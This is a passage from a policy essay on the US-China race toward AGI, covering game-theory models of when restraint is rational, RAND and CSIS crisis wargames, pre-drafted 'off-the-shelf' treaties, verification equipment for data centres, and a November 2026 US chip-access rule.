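| 90% | 21.6 | 24 |

If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, an agreement can work even when violations are detected slowly. If the chance is 50 per cent, detection has to be quick, and at 90 per cent, it no longer helps. This supports pessimism about reaching an agreement late in the race. The equipment for checking what a data centre is computing is also unfinished, and two governments that suddenly wanted it could not build and test it in a few weeks.

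The model assumes that the two countries are identical, agree about the risks and cannot attack each other. In reality, the United States is ahead, and the two governments may judge the dangers differently. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2026) adds the possibility of attack. In its simplest version, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons and the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible once shared dangers, such as misuse, have built up.

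### What players do in crisis games

Neither model can predict which fear real officials would feel more strongly. RAND has tried to find out by running crisis games. By October 2025 it had run 52 games based on nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the project. In each two-hour game, participants act as the US president's senior advisers and recommend a response to the crisis.

The scenario closest to the end of a race is Two Moonshots, which RAND has run six times. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to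 humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

Players who thought that AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Such a hurried response would leave little time to negotiate with Beijing. Players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage would last, which amounts to estimating g.

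RAND ran an exercise four times about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, a crisis that begins with an AI accident instead of a rival's success. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players needed to know who was responsible and wished they had entered the crisis with a detailed plan.

*Beyond human control* (2025) describes 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers playing Intelligence Rising, a game about AI and geopolitics, in Paris. Within an hour, in the imaginary year 2026, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

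Players in crisis games do not always act on fear of a rival's AI. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran such games with security professionals and randomly varied the conditions they faced, including the level of the rival's AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this level had no observable effect on the players' strategy. But the games concerned the military AI of the time, and players might react differently to a rival on the verge of superintelligence.

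### How much a game can show

Nobody can observe a real crisis over AGI, so games are one of the few ways to see how people might reason in one. A War on the Rocks article on nuclear gaming argues that a game played only once or twice is valuable partly because it shows how players reach their decisions. RAND's games show that experienced people given the same facts can recommend opposite policies, and they show which beliefs divide them. Six runs are far too few to estimate how often a real government would choose either policy.

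To test causes, researchers need "analytic games", as another War on the Rocks article calls them, which are repeated many times with the variables controlled. CSIS's random variation is a step toward this. Researchers could usefully test the effect of timing by giving American and Chinese teams the same draft agreement and varying only how soon the teams expect AGI.

In the RAND games, the players advised an American president and the Chinese programme was scripted. The games therefore show that some Americans would want an agreement, but not whether Beijing would accept one. The Paris game has a similar weakness, because the moderator decided that a chip ban made an invasion more likely. That result is evidence of what the game's designers believe about China, not of how Chinese leaders would behave.

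The players may also be more careful than the person they are advising. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes two experts who doubted that a cyberattack of unclear origin would lead to war. One said that if the power grid failed, "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion". Nonzero points out that both assumed a judicious American leader. The players also have nothing at stake in a game, whereas a real president might fear losing office or the country. That pressure could make a leader more cautious or more reckless, and a two-hour exercise cannot show which.

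### Drafting agreements before anyone wants them

If fear makes leaders willing to sign but leaves them no time to negotiate, officials could write the agreement beforehand. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties and protocols for an AI crisis. Its example is the agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. The United States led the drafting of an amendment years before governments were ready for it, which helped them agree quickly in Kigali in 2016.

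The draft would settle the main obligations, the wording and the broad approach to compliance. It would have separate parts, so that governments could use whichever fitted the crisis. Governments would need enforcement bodies ready to apply it. They could also agree in advance on red lines that would trigger particular steps, such as reporting a threat. Agreeing on a draft would not oblige any government to sign it, so governments could leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until later.

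This makes a draft easier to write but less useful in an AI race, where enforcement is most of the problem. Kigali was also an easier case, because governments did not fear that refrigerants would let a rival dominate the world. Chatham House concedes that using a draft would still depend on political will at the time. An accident that frightened both countries might create that will. But if the crisis was that one country was about to win, that country would have the least reason to sign.

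The Center for American Progress proposes that Washington and Beijing define now what kind of "genuine security threat" from AI would lead them to slow the most advanced development. Defining it early helps because neither government yet knows exactly who will benefit from the definition. But the United States is ahead and could expect to reach the threshold first, so it would have to slow down first, which is the kind of unequal burden that NIPP objects to. The two governments could reduce this inequality by agreeing that both would slow down when either country crossed the threshold.

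IFP recommends preparing for a slowdown without committing to one. It wants the two governments to use their new AI dialogue to develop guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. They would also discuss which verification technologies they might use, and whether to inspect each other or rely on a third party. The US government would work with industry to build test facilities and a data centre designed to be fully verifiable. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing without anyone's permission.

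Developing and testing the equipment in advance is probably the most useful of the proposals, because governments could not speed up that work even if they were frightened. Once the equipment was ready, they would only have to decide whether to use it. China would lose little by discussing the equipment, though it might suspect the United States of trying to learn how Chinese data centres work.

Even a good draft needs capable people to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agencies must be able to test models, define thresholds, balance economic and security interests, and authorise the next step. Without that capacity, it says, leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". So far, the September agreement fits that description. Turnover makes the problem worse in the United States, where much of the bureaucracy's leadership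 can change every four years.

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

In its report, IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it expects to give Washington more time and leverage. It estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing capacity for AI and a lead of about eight months. It thinks stricter controls and action against distillation could extend this lead to more than two years in the best case.

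Washington has acted on part of this advice. On 19 November, the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule on advanced AI chips took effect. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for such chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to IFP, the White House says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained Kimi K3 on chips it rented through cloud services in Thailand. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more.

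The two governments still talked that week despite the rule, whereas in 2022 Beijing cancelled military talks over a visit to Taiwan. But this evidence covers only a few weeks, and the rule will hurt more once Chinese companies begin to miss their release dates. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington to test the improvement in relations.

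The measures may have survived because they avoid the main dispute. An incident channel and a promise of human control take no computing power from either country and do not slow its laboratories. The chip rule affects the race, and the United States imposed it without China's consent. It may also make later restraint harder. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States would deny them the benefits of AGI as it now denies them chips, their estimate of B will fall. In the first example, if B fell from 40 to 20, g would rise from 12 to 16, and each country would have to be 80 per cent confident in its rival, instead of 60 per cent, before holding back.

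IFP would answer that a longer lead lets the United States slow down safely and negotiate from strength. This is plausible if Washington intends to use the lead that way, and American companies with a two-year lead would have less excuse for skipping tests. But leverage helps only if Washington is willing to trade it, and Bessent's proposal in September left out export controls. A two-year American lead could also finally convince Beijing that it was losing.

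The events of November therefore support the case for agreeing on accident measures during the race, but they are weak evidence of whether rivals would accept limits on the race itself. A better test would be whether Beijing agreed to discuss inspection equipment while the chip controls remained in force, because verification bears directly on who wins.
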